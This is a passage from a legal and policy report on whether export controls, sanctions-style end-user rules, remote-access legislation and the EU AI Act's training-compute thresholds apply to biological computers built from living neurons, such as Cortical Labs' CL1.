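The word "modulation" fits a machine that delivers feedback to change how its cells respond better than it fits a culture that merely sits in an incubator. Such a culture's connections drift all the time, but a sceptic could fairly object that a change nobody controls isn't "modulation".

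### Empty machines, electrode arrays and frozen cells

A biological computer's hardware may well cross a border without its neurons. The National University of Singapore grows the neurons for its CL1s, so the machines presumably arrived without any. A CL1 without neurons has no connections to modulate, so it is hard to call it a neural computer, but it could still be "specially designed" related equipment for one.

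The US regulations define "specially designed" in two steps. The first step covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the functions that the entry describes, or if it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item. The second step excludes some of these items. For example, a part isn't specially designed if it has the same function, performance, form and fit as one in an unlisted product already in production. The second step can also exclude parts that a company developed for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products.

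The releases apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, so a complete piece of equipment, such as a CL1 without cells, can't use them. If a CL1 with living neurons is a neural computer, the box that feeds, stimulates and records from the neurons has the properties responsible for making that computer work. Shipping the machine without cells would therefore probably not avoid the control.

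Electrode arrays have a better chance of release. Several companies sell them for drug testing and basic research, and an array that fits both ordinary recording systems and biological computers should qualify. An array that Cortical Labs shaped to fit only the CL1 might not.

Cells are the least likely to need a licence under this entry. A vial of frozen neurons looks more like a material than a component, and Wassenaar's 1998 computer chapter listed no materials. Even if an official classified the cells as components, a release would probably apply, because laboratories use the same kinds of neurons in ordinary dishes to study diseases and drugs. A supplier that developed a cell line only for computing would have a weaker claim to that release.

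| What crosses the border | Does 4A004 plausibly apply? | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| CL1 with living neurons | Yes, on balance | Whether real neurons can "mimic" neurons |
| CL1 without cells | Yes, if the complete machine is a neural computer | Whether it is related equipment |
| Electrode array made only for the CL1 | Perhaps | Whether an unlisted product uses an equivalent array |
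| General-purpose electrode array | Probably not | Release for parts with other uses |
| Frozen neurons | Probably not | Whether cells are components at all |

### What a "yes" would mean in the United States

The United States controls all of 4A004 for national security reasons, under "NS Column 2" of the Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) explains, for another entry, that exporters need a licence for every country with an X in that column. China has an X, and so does Singapore, which isn't a member of Wassenaar, but most US allies don't. The bureau last revised the column thoroughly in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), based partly on the risk that buyers in a country would pass goods on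 to someone else.

The eCFR lists 4A004 as eligible for LVS, an exception for shipments of limited value that lets exporters send items worth up to $5,000 to certain countries without a licence. A CL1 costs around $35,000, and exporters may not split an order to get below the limit. A spare electrode array could well qualify, but only if it is going to one of the eligible countries, which include Singapore but not China.

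The limit has been $5,000 since at least about 2001, when *Category 4* gave the same figure, so inflation has made the exception smaller. Other exceptions can apply, for instance to replacement parts, government users or trade with certain friendly countries. The GBS exception, which covers many less sensitive goods, isn't available for neural computers.

Two sub-entries, 4A004.z.1 and z.2, cover neural computers that also meet the performance limits of 4A090, which means they contain an over-limit AI chip. These machines are also subject to the licence requirements for AI chips and lose the $5,000 exception. A standard CL1 almost certainly contains no such chip, so z.1 and z.2 don't affect it. The sub-entries do show that 4A004.b works independently of the AI chip controls, since the drafters treated an over-limit chip as something a neural computer may or may not have.

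If 4A004 covers computers made of living neurons, related software and know-how would be affected too. Entry 4D001 covers software specially designed or modified to develop or produce the computers in 4A004. The version of about 2001 in *Category 4* also covered software for their "use", which could have included programs written to run on neurons. The current entry omits "use", so a customer's experiment code should be outside it. Another entry, 4D002, covered software supporting controlled technology until 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it as no longer in use and of no concern to national security.

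Entry 4E001 covers technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop or produce a controlled computer. It comes under the stricter NS Column 1, which requires a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applies. The entry could cover an unpublished method for making cultures learn more reliably. Published information is exempt, including the detailed laboratory protocol in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, so the control would mostly affect companies that keep their methods secret.

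### The same entry in other countries

Wassenaar's decisions aren't legally binding by themselves. Members agree on the lists by consensus, and each government then writes them into its own law. The European Union puts them in Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civil and military uses. The United Kingdom kept the EU's structure after leaving. Australia puts them in its Defence and Strategic Goods List, and Switzerland puts them in an annex to its Goods Control Ordinance. Singapore copies the lists voluntarily.

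All of these lists include neural computers under the number 4A004, with essentially the same definition. The arguments about "mimic" and "hardware" therefore apply to each list, and authorities in different countries could resolve them differently.

The consequences of a listing differ by country. The $5,000 exception, the Country Chart and the sub-entries for AI chips are American. The EU has a general authorisation that lets exporters send most listed goods to a small group of close partners, including Australia, Switzerland and the United States, without applying each time. The detailed test for "specially designed" is also American. Wassenaar has no agreed definition of the phrase, so officials elsewhere use its ordinary meaning. This could help the supplier of a general-purpose electrode array, but it is unlikely to help the manufacturer of a complete CL1.

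Entry 4A004 on the Swiss list controls goods that leave the country, so it matters less for FinalSpark, which rents out access to its machines instead of shipping them.

### Example: a CL1 from Melbourne to Singapore

Suppose Cortical Labs sends an empty CL1 from Melbourne to the medical school in Singapore, which will add its own neurons. Australian law applies because the goods leave Australia. If the machine is on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, the company needs a permit from the Department of Defence. The price makes no difference, and neither does Singapore's good relationship with Australia. (Since 2024 Australia has exempted much of its trade with the United Kingdom and the United States, but not with Singapore.)

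The company would have to decide whether the complete machine is a neural computer, and then whether the empty box is specially designed for one. If both are true, it also needed permits for the 20 units now in Singapore, assuming they came from Australia. Those units are worth about $700,000 at list price. A permit would probably not be hard to get, since the buyer is a civilian medical school in a friendly country. But the company would still face paperwork and delay, perhaps for each new batch if the plan for 1,000 units goes ahead.

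American rules could also apply, because they cover some foreign products that contain US-made parts. For a destination like Singapore, they generally cover a product if more than 25% of its value comes from US parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination. The CL1's processor and FPGA may be American designs, but controlled parts are unlikely to make up a quarter of the value of a $35,000 machine.

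Once the CL1 is in Singapore, Singapore's own export control list applies to any further shipment. The university could use the machine freely but might need a Singaporean permit to send it to a partner in another country.

### Example: a CL1 from the United States to China

Suppose an American university wants to lend its CL1 to a laboratory in Shanghai. The machine was made in Australia, but US export rules cover everything in the United States, wherever it came from. A loan counts as an export, just as a sale does.

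If 4A004.b applies, the university needs a licence, because China has an X in NS Column 2. The sale meets neither the price nor the destination condition of the low-value exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security would then consider the buyer, the purpose and especially whether the machine could contribute to China's military capabilities. A civilian laboratory studying epilepsy would have a reasonable chance of approval, much better than that of a laboratory with ties to the military.

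If 4A004.b doesn't apply, the machine might still fall under 4A994, a catch-all entry for less sensitive computers. Paragraph k of that entry covers hybrid computers with analog-to-digital converters that have at least 32 channels, a resolution of at least 14 bits plus a sign bit, and a rate of at least 200,000 conversions a second. The paragraph survives in the US list from a 1990s Wassenaar control. The CL1 has 60 usable electrodes, and reading each one 25,000 times a second takes 1.5 million conversions a second. Whether the machine meets paragraph k depends on whether it is a hybrid computer and on the design and resolution of its converters.

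4A994 requires a licence only for anti-terrorism reasons, which don't apply to China. If the machine falls outside 4A994 too, it is EAR99. Either way, the university could send it to Shanghai without a licence, unless something about the laboratory or its work triggers another rule.

The outcome therefore depends on what an old definition means and has little to do with computing power. Exporters can send many ordinary graphics cards to China without a licence, even though those cards are far more useful for AI than a CL1 is today.

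### How to get a ruling

US exporters normally classify their own products and are liable if they get it wrong. When the text is unclear, they can file a classification request with the Bureau of Industry and Security, submitting a technical description and sales literature online. The regulations give the bureau 14 days to answer, although difficult cases can take longer. Companies can also ask for an advisory opinion on how a rule applies to a planned transaction. In Australia, the Department of Defence assesses on request whether a product is on the list.

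A useful request for the CL1 would cover the machine with living neurons, the empty machine and the electrode array separately, since the answers may differ. It would also have to describe frankly what the cells can learn, because a company that tells investors its neurons adapt to data would have difficulty denying it to the bureau.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in silicon, are the closest comparison. Intel's research chip Loihi can adjust the strength of connections between its artificial neurons while it runs. Akida, from the Australian company BrainChip, can learn new categories on the chip. Both plainly imitate neurons, so the word "mimic" isn't a problem for them. Paragraph 3A001.a.9 would have been the natural place for such chips, but it was deleted. Because a chip isn't a computer, 4A004 could now cover them only as components of a neural computer, or once someone has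 built them into one.

If the bureau has classified a computer built around Loihi or Akida as a neural computer, then it still applies 4A004.b and reads it broadly, and the entry probably covers a CL1 as well. If it has classified such a machine as an ordinary computer, Cortical Labs could argue that the entry is narrower than it looks. Outsiders may not be able to find out which is true, because the bureau generally keeps individual companies' classifications confidential.

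## Which other rules reach the cells, the equipment, the buyers and remote users?

A biological computer that matches no entry on any control list can still need an export licence, because some rules depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. These rules apply to almost any product, including nutrient fluid and the CL1. Rules about human cells matter less, because most deal with pathogens, genetic data or the treatment of donors and usually don't cover a vial of laboratory-grown neurons.

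The biggest gap is remote use. Export controls mostly regulate the movement of goods, software and know-how, but a customer abroad who runs code on neurons in Melbourne receives only data.

### Buyers on the Entity List

The US Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, often even for goods that others in the same country can buy without one. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

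In December 2021 the committee added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says they were added because they used biotechnology to support China's armed forces, including work on "purported brain-control weaponry". The notice doesn't explain what this weaponry is, and the word "purported" suggests that officials weren't confirming it exists. According to Fox Business' *Commerce Dept blacklists 37 entities over ties to China, Iran military modernization*, the government said it could not allow US products that support medical science to be diverted to uses that harm national security.

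The licence requirement covers everything under US export jurisdiction, including EAR99 items. No licence exceptions are available, and the bureau (BIS) presumes that it will refuse an application. Suppose again that an American university wants to lend its CL1 to a laboratory in China, and that the machine is EAR99. The university can normally send it to an ordinary civilian laboratory without a licence, but to lend it to the Academy's Institute of Basic Medicine, it needs a licence and almost certainly won't get one. The same goes for a spare electrode array or a vial of frozen neurons from an American supplier.

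The list has less effect on Cortical Labs. A CL1 shipped from Melbourne is an Australian product, and US rules cover it only if it contains enough controlled American parts or depends on certain American technology.

A listed institute could also buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended that rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

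### Military buyers and weapons programmes

The US rule on military end uses and end users covers only items on a special list when the buyer is in China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's overview of these controls. That list consists of numbered control entries, so it doesn't include EAR99 items. For Russia and Belarus, the rule covers all items under US jurisdiction. An American exporter could therefore, in principle, sell an EAR99 biological computer without a licence to a Chinese military hospital that isn't on the Entity List, but would need a licence to sell the same machine to a Russian one.

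BIS can close this gap in a particular case by informing an exporter that a specific transaction needs a licence. The exporter must then stop the shipment, even if it is already on its way. A separate rule on military intelligence also covers EAR99 items and applies to China as well as Russia.

Other US rules cover any item that an exporter knows will go to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Such a programme might use a biological computer as a laboratory instrument, though it would have little use for it as a computer. Toxicologists already expose neurons on electrode arrays to chemicals to see how their firing changes, and a chemical weapons programme could test nerve agents in the same way. If the exporter knew of such a plan, the sale would need a licence whether or not the machine counts as a "neural computer".

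Many other governments have similar rules, known as catch-all controls. In the European Union, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the goods may be intended for a chemical or biological weapons programme. The EU rules also cover some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Australia, Switzerland and Singapore also have catch-all controls against weapons of mass destruction, and Australia's defence minister can block a shipment of unlisted goods for a harmful military use. These powers matter more than the Entity List for a CL1 shipped from Melbourne.

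Catch-all controls work only if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer is doing. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) point out that this knowledge has to come from intelligence services or the exporter. They add that young biotechnology companies often have few staff to check customers. A small manufacturer could find it hard to spot a military laboratory that orders through a civilian university.

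### The laboratory equipment and the cells

Export controls on biology mostly cover things that can make people, animals or crops ill. The US rules, for example, list the know-how to produce the Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and the toxin ricin (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). Healthy human neurons and stem cells are neither pathogens nor toxins, so these entries don't cover them.

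The same family of controls includes equipment for growing and filtering organisms. A CL1 does both, but its life support is far below the sizes at which the controls start: 20 litres for fermenters and one square metre of filter area for complete filtration systems.

In January 2025 BIS created a more relevant entry, 3A069, which covers certain advanced flow cytometers and mass spectrometers. A flow cytometer passes cells one at a time through a laser beam to identify them, and some models also sort them. The mass spectrometers covered analyse intact proteins. BIS worried that these instruments produce detailed biological data that can train AI models, and it mentioned brain-machine interfaces and human performance enhancement among the possible military uses.

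A laboratory might use a flow cytometer to check how many of its stem cells have become neurons. Entry 3A069 covers some flow cytometers and could therefore make it harder for a laboratory in China to set up an advanced production line. However, it doesn't cover the cells or simpler cytometers, which are good enough for routine checks.

Since April 2025, the US Justice Department's data security rule has restricted transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It also covers human biospecimens, because a laboratory can read a donor's genome from a sample. The rule defines biospecimens to include tissue, blood and "other human-derived material", which is broad enough to cover neurons grown from a donor's blood cells.

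But the rule counts donors rather than cells. For genomes, it applies to material from more than 100 Americans within twelve months. All the neurons from one stem-cell line carry essentially the same genome, so a supplier could send billions of them to Shanghai and they would count as one donor. A bank of stem cells from 150 American donors would be over the limit. The rule exempts material that the recipient will use only to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but that exemption doesn't cover computing.

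China's rules on human genetic resources have no such minimum for cells. They cover organs, tissues and cells that contain human genetic material, and sending these out of China requires approval. Foreign organisations also cannot collect them in China themselves. The government wrote the rules mainly to stop foreigners from exploiting the genetic material of the Chinese population, and partly for biosecurity. A vial of living neurons grown from a Chinese donor's cells would probably need approval, even though it is harmless and comes from one person. It is less clear that approval would be needed for a foreign cell line that a Chinese laboratory bought and then sends abroad. These rules could be a bigger obstacle than any control on computers for a foreign company that wanted to grow its neurons in China.

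Tissue law generally doesn't restrict such shipments. In the United Kingdom, the Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't treat material created outside the body as coming from a human body, so most of its rules don't apply to laboratory-grown neurons. In Victoria, where Cortical Labs has its headquarters, the law bans most trade in human tissue and defines tissue to include substances extracted from the body. The neurons in a CL1 were not themselves extracted from a body, though they came from adult cells that were. Legislators wrote such laws to prevent the sale of organs and the use of people's remains without permission, so a court would probably hesitate to extend them to a computer part.

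Donor consent can still limit what a company does with cells. A donor who signed a form for medical research may not have agreed to a commercial computing service, and suppliers often pass such limits on to their customers by contract. If a company ignores them, the donor may have a legal claim, but perhaps not to ownership of the cells. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor should have told a patient about plans to use his cells commercially, but rejected the patient's claim that he still owned them. Consent rules protect the donor and don't require anyone to check whether the buyer of the neurons works for an army.

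### The inquiry into brain-computer interfaces

On 26 October 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for public comments on export controls for certain brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer. The request was part of a search for "emerging technologies" essential to national security, which a 2018 law requires the government to identify and control. The listing of the Chinese military institutes followed less than two months later. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, later cited that listing when she argued that nobody could reject export controls on the technology outright, given its "nefarious uses".

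Brain-implant companies objected at a conference that the Commerce Department hosted in February 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Brain-implant companies balk at moves to regulate their nascent tech* reports that many described military applications as far off and said they relied on foreign suppliers, investors and researchers. Matt Angle of Paradromics asked for more "carrot" and less "stick". Marcus Gerhardt, the head of Blackrock Neurotech, warned that losing access to chip manufacturers in China would "break [the industry's] neck". His objection is about production more than sales. Sending a controlled design to a factory abroad is itself an export, so a control meant to keep implants away from the Chinese military could also stop an American company from having parts made in China.

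No export control specifically covered brain-computer interfaces at the time of the conference, and BIS doesn't seem to have introduced one since. The closest control is perhaps entry 3A069, since BIS gave brain-machine interfaces as one reason for controlling the laboratory instruments.

A control on these interfaces could have covered biological computers by accident. An earlier BIS notice, from 2018, gave "direct neural interfaces" as an example of the technology. Electrodes underneath a neural culture fit that phrase quite well, though the officials were presumably thinking of implants and headsets for people. If BIS returns to the subject, a definition that refers to the brain of a living person would exclude Cortical Labs' CL1, but one that refers to neurons might cover it.

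### Running code on neurons in another country

Export law has dealt with remote use mainly for ordinary cloud computing, and for a long time US officials did not treat using a distant computer as exporting it.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this approach through three BIS opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity isn't the exporter of what customers create with it and send abroad. In 2011 it added that such a company doesn't need export licences for foreign IT staff just because customers keep controlled data on its system. In 2014 it decided that letting people use software online isn't an export as long as they don't download it. These opinions depend on their facts, and none concerned neurons, but they help explain how Chinese companies could generally rent, in other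 countries, the advanced chips that BIS prevented them from buying.

Entry 4A004.b has the same weakness. If a CL1 is a "neural computer", an American university needs a licence to send one to a laboratory in Shanghai. If the university keeps the machine and gives the laboratory a login, it probably doesn't export the machine. The laboratory could then run its experiments without a licence, unless the university also handed over controlled technology, such as an unpublished method for making cultures learn. The Entity List has a similar limit, since it restricts exports and transfers to the institutes it names.

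Rules on services cover remote use only for particular customers or purposes, so most remote use falls outside them. US economic sanctions generally forbid Americans to sell computer time to people on the government's sanctions list. Export rules also restrict what Americans may do for certain weapons and military-intelligence programmes anywhere in the world. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, Americans may not provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. An American employee in Melbourne who set up an account for such a programme could therefore break US law even if no American product was involved. Australia's 1995 law against weapons of mass destruction also covers services.

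### The new rule for rented AI chips

The US rule of November 2026 is meant to close the cloud gap for AI chips by controlling the supply of chips to data centres rather than each customer's login. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese companies, among others.

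A data centre that buys its chips for other customers may also need a licence if it later starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company. Data centres that already did so before the rule appeared have 90 days to get one. Spreading a customer's work over several sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work together as one system, because the rule adds up their capacity. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

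The rule does not apply to renting out neurons, even if Cortical Labs linked all its machines in Melbourne and Singapore for one Chinese customer, because those machines almost certainly contain none of the chips that the rule covers. A data centre that ran large AI models next to the neurons could come under the rule because of its chips, as any other data centre could.

The earlier legal position may have been less clear than cloud companies assumed. Morrison Foerster note that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legality of older data centre arrangements. BIS presents the change in the rule as a logical extension of the existing controls on sales to Chinese-owned companies.

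### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would go further and let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it in June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

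The *Remote Access Security Act*, as debated in the House (Congressional Record, 2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item that is under US export jurisdiction and in a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The definition doesn't mention chips, AI or computing power. A CL1 in the United States is under US jurisdiction even if it is EAR99, so the bill would allow BIS to require a licence for a foreign person to log in to it remotely if the Secretary found such a risk.

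The definition refers only to "a foreign person", without naming any countries, although Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's supporters, told the House that it covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. A user in London would count too if BIS wrote its rules that broadly.

BIS would still have to issue regulations, and nothing suggests that it would start with neurons. The bill's sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips. The Senate version that Latham & Watkins describe refers to training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance. A neural culture that steers a simulated agent around a small grid can't do any of this. But the 2024 version included remote access to quantum computers, so legislators have been willing to name a type of machine before it competes with AI chips.

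The bill would also leave out most of the neurons that customers can rent today. Cortical Labs' machines in Melbourne and FinalSpark's in Switzerland come under US jurisdiction only if they contain enough American parts or technology. Australia and Switzerland would have to write their own rules on remote access to cover these machines reliably.

### A closer comparison: laboratories that scientists operate remotely

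Cloud laboratories are a better legal comparison than AI data centres in one respect, because their customers, like remote users of living-neuron computers, manipulate biological material from far away. A customer designs an experiment on a website, robots carry it out, and the customer downloads the results. In their SIPRI paper, Brockmann and colleagues examine where export controls could apply at each step of this process.

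The most familiar part of export control covers shipments of goods. A customer may send samples to a cloud laboratory and get products back, and either shipment can need a licence. Someone who rents a CL1 in Melbourne sends and receives no samples, because the company grows the neurons itself, so there is no shipment for these rules to cover.

The data sent to remote users might also be controlled as "technology", which legally means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Data from a cloud laboratory might include a way to make a toxic chemical, but a CL1 produces mainly the times and shapes of electrical pulses, which would be of little use for building another CL1. Much of this data would probably also count as basic research, which is generally exempt. A customer who tested nerve agents on neurons would get more sensitive data, but someone in the laboratory would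 have to add the chemical.

The rules for software are less certain because, as Brockmann and colleagues point out, governments disagree about whether giving someone online access to controlled software counts as an export. A provider could therefore need a licence in one country for a service that needs none in another. This matters to biological computers only if some of their software is on a control list. That could happen, for example, if a government regards the CL1 as a neural computer and decides that the software is specially designed to develop one.

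The last possibility is technical assistance, such as training or advice. An automated service "does not readily fit" the usual definitions, according to the paper, but that may change if the provider's staff help a customer design an experiment. An engineer who spends a week improving a customer's encoder could therefore create more legal risk for Cortical Labs than a website that gives the same customer a login.

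Brockmann and colleagues conclude that export controls offer only limited oversight of cloud laboratories. They also say that customers are hard to check, because a provider can ask for a university affiliation, but a government that wants to hide a weapons programme may be able to supply a genuine one. But automated laboratories record every instruction and result, which could help investigators afterwards. A provider of biological computers can keep similar records of the code its customers run. These would show what someone did with the neurons but not necessarily why, and prosecutors in many countries have to prove intent.

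## Do training-compute thresholds in AI laws count what neurons do?

Training-compute thresholds don't count what neurons do. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds in arithmetic operations on numbers, which neurons don't perform in the sense these laws use. If a company trained a model partly on chips and partly through a neural culture, only the chips' operations would count towards the threshold.

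AI law can still apply to biological computers. In the EU, a machine that computes with living cells can be an "AI system", and the European Commission can regulate a very capable model even if its operation count is low. The three states have no such power, so their laws don't cover any model below the threshold, however capable it is.

### Is a biological computer an AI system in the EU?

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition doesn't mention digital technology or electronics. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify quantum computers as machine-based, along with "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational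 capacity" (paragraph 13).

The guidelines are non-binding by their own terms, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. They still matter because the Act required the Commission to write them, national authorities will probably follow them, and the Commission would find it awkward to argue against them in court. A company that wanted to stay outside the Act could cite paragraph 12, which requires AI systems to be "based on machine operations", or the conclusion, which talks about deciding whether a "software system" is an AI system. But those phrases are general, and paragraph 13 deals with biological systems directly.

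A biological computer also has to meet the rest of the definition. In Cortical Labs' food-finding game, no human specifies the system's moves, so it has some autonomy. The moves change a virtual environment, and the feedback gives the system an objective. The definition doesn't require the system to keep learning after deployment, although a neural culture may well do so.

The difficult part is deciding whether the system infers how to produce outputs. The Act's recital 12 (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The encoder and decoder in the game are fixed rules of this kind, so only the cells could be inferring anything. If a culture improves through feedback, the process looks a lot like reinforcement learning, which the Commission describes as learning by trial and error. A culture that doesn't improve is harder to classify,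 because the system might then amount to fixed rules applied to the output of noisy tissue.

The Commission also excludes systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A program of a few lines that turns towards the strongest smell would probably find the food at least as well as the neurons do. A company could therefore argue that today's cultures perform too simply to count. That argument might succeed, but the Commission's examples are all trivial estimates from past data, and learning to act is a different kind of task.

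Whether a CL1 contains or forms an AI system probably depends on what it is doing. It plausibly does when it plays a game or controls a robot, but plausibly doesn't when it is used in a drug test.

The classification makes little practical difference to most owners. The Commission notes that the Act places no requirements on the "vast majority" of AI systems, and Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Most buyers of the CL1 are research laboratories. The classification would matter if, for example, an employer used a biological computer to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The rules would apply even though neurons did the ranking.

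### From AI system to general-purpose model

The Act's compute threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which have their own chapter. The guidelines on AI systems expressly don't address the difference between systems and models, so paragraph 13 doesn't establish that a neural culture can be a model. The Act doesn't define "AI model". The term usually means a trained network that a developer can copy and distribute, and nobody can copy a trained culture. But the Act treats access over the internet as a way of supplying a model, so the inability to copy a culture may not rule it out.

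A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, according to its *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts.

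Specialised models don't count as general-purpose AI models, even above 10^23 operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives models for transcription, weather forecasting and gaming as examples. A culture that plays *Pong* or *Doom* would therefore fail on generality as well as on the operation count. The thresholds could matter for neurons mainly when a culture is part of a large language model or helps to train it.

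### What the AI Act counts

Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test for serious dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. A model can fall into this group under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, but the developer can contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

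Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these as real numbers that computers typically represent by an integer of fixed precision, scaled by an exponent. For example, a computer can store 0.15625 as 5 × 2^−5. The definition is broad for digital equipment because it includes assignments, which only give a variable a value.

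The definition of a floating-point operation doesn't fit neurons. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value within a range, but the cell doesn't represent that voltage as an integer and an exponent. The word "typically" in the definition leaves a little room for other representations, but the cell would still have to operate on numbers of some kind, and a voltage isn't a number until something measures it.

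Oddly, the Act would not count a neuron firing in a biological computer, but it could count the recording of that firing. When the electronics record the pulse, the software stores the voltage as a floating-point number, and this counts if it is part of training because it is an assignment.

Unlike total processing performance in the chip controls, the AI Act's unit ignores bit length, so an 8-bit floating-point operation counts as much as a 64-bit one. The Act's definition leaves out integer operations as well as the activity of neurons, so under a literal reading, a model trained entirely with integers would have a total of zero.

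### How developers estimate the total

The Commission's guidance on general-purpose models has an annex on estimating training compute. Developers can either track their use of graphics processors or calculate the operations from the model's architecture, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

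operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average share of the peak achieved

For the usual kind of language model, the architecture method is even simpler:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

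Neither method works for a neural culture. In a CL1, only the ordinary processor has a peak number of floating-point operations per second. Nobody knows how many connections a particular culture has, and the connections change during training. A developer could still use both methods for the conventional parts of a hybrid.

Besides the main training run, the estimate has to include fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the generation of synthetic data (training material made by a computer), both mentioned in Recital 111 of the Act. A developer that used a large digital model to produce exercises for a hybrid would therefore have to add the operations the model performed to produce them.

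The guidance also covers distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and counts the operations used for the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. If a neural culture took the larger model's place, this rule would add nothing for the cells' own learning, because that learning has no operation count.

### Regulating a model without counting

The threshold only creates a presumption, and a model can have systemic risk without reaching it. Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models (quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*). If neurons ever helped a model reach that level with few digital operations, the model would still be covered.

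The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. Some of these make little sense for neurons, but test results and user numbers don't depend on the hardware.

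Annex XIII also allows training computation to be indicated by other measures, such as the cost, duration or energy consumption of training. These figures exist for neural cultures. At the measured median of 22.7 watts per unit, the 1,000 CL1s planned for a site in Singapore would use about 200,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. Training a model with 10^25 operations on H100s, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would take about 4.9 million kilowatt-hours for the chips alone, or about 25 times as much. Energy is a crude guide to computation, though, because most of the electricity in a CL1 may go to pumps and heating.

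The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3). The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's member governments object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. It is less certain that the Commission could use this power to replace floating-point operations with a different unit. Updating the criteria in Annex XIII, also by delegated act, looks like a safer route.

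The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", but the 10^25 threshold and the designation power appear to be unchanged. The regulation entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says it mainly delays duties for many high-risk systems, prohibits some further uses, makes it easier to use personal data to detect bias, and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

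The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that relied on neurons to stay below 10^25 would run a real risk of enforcement if its model were good enough to attract attention.

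### The three state laws

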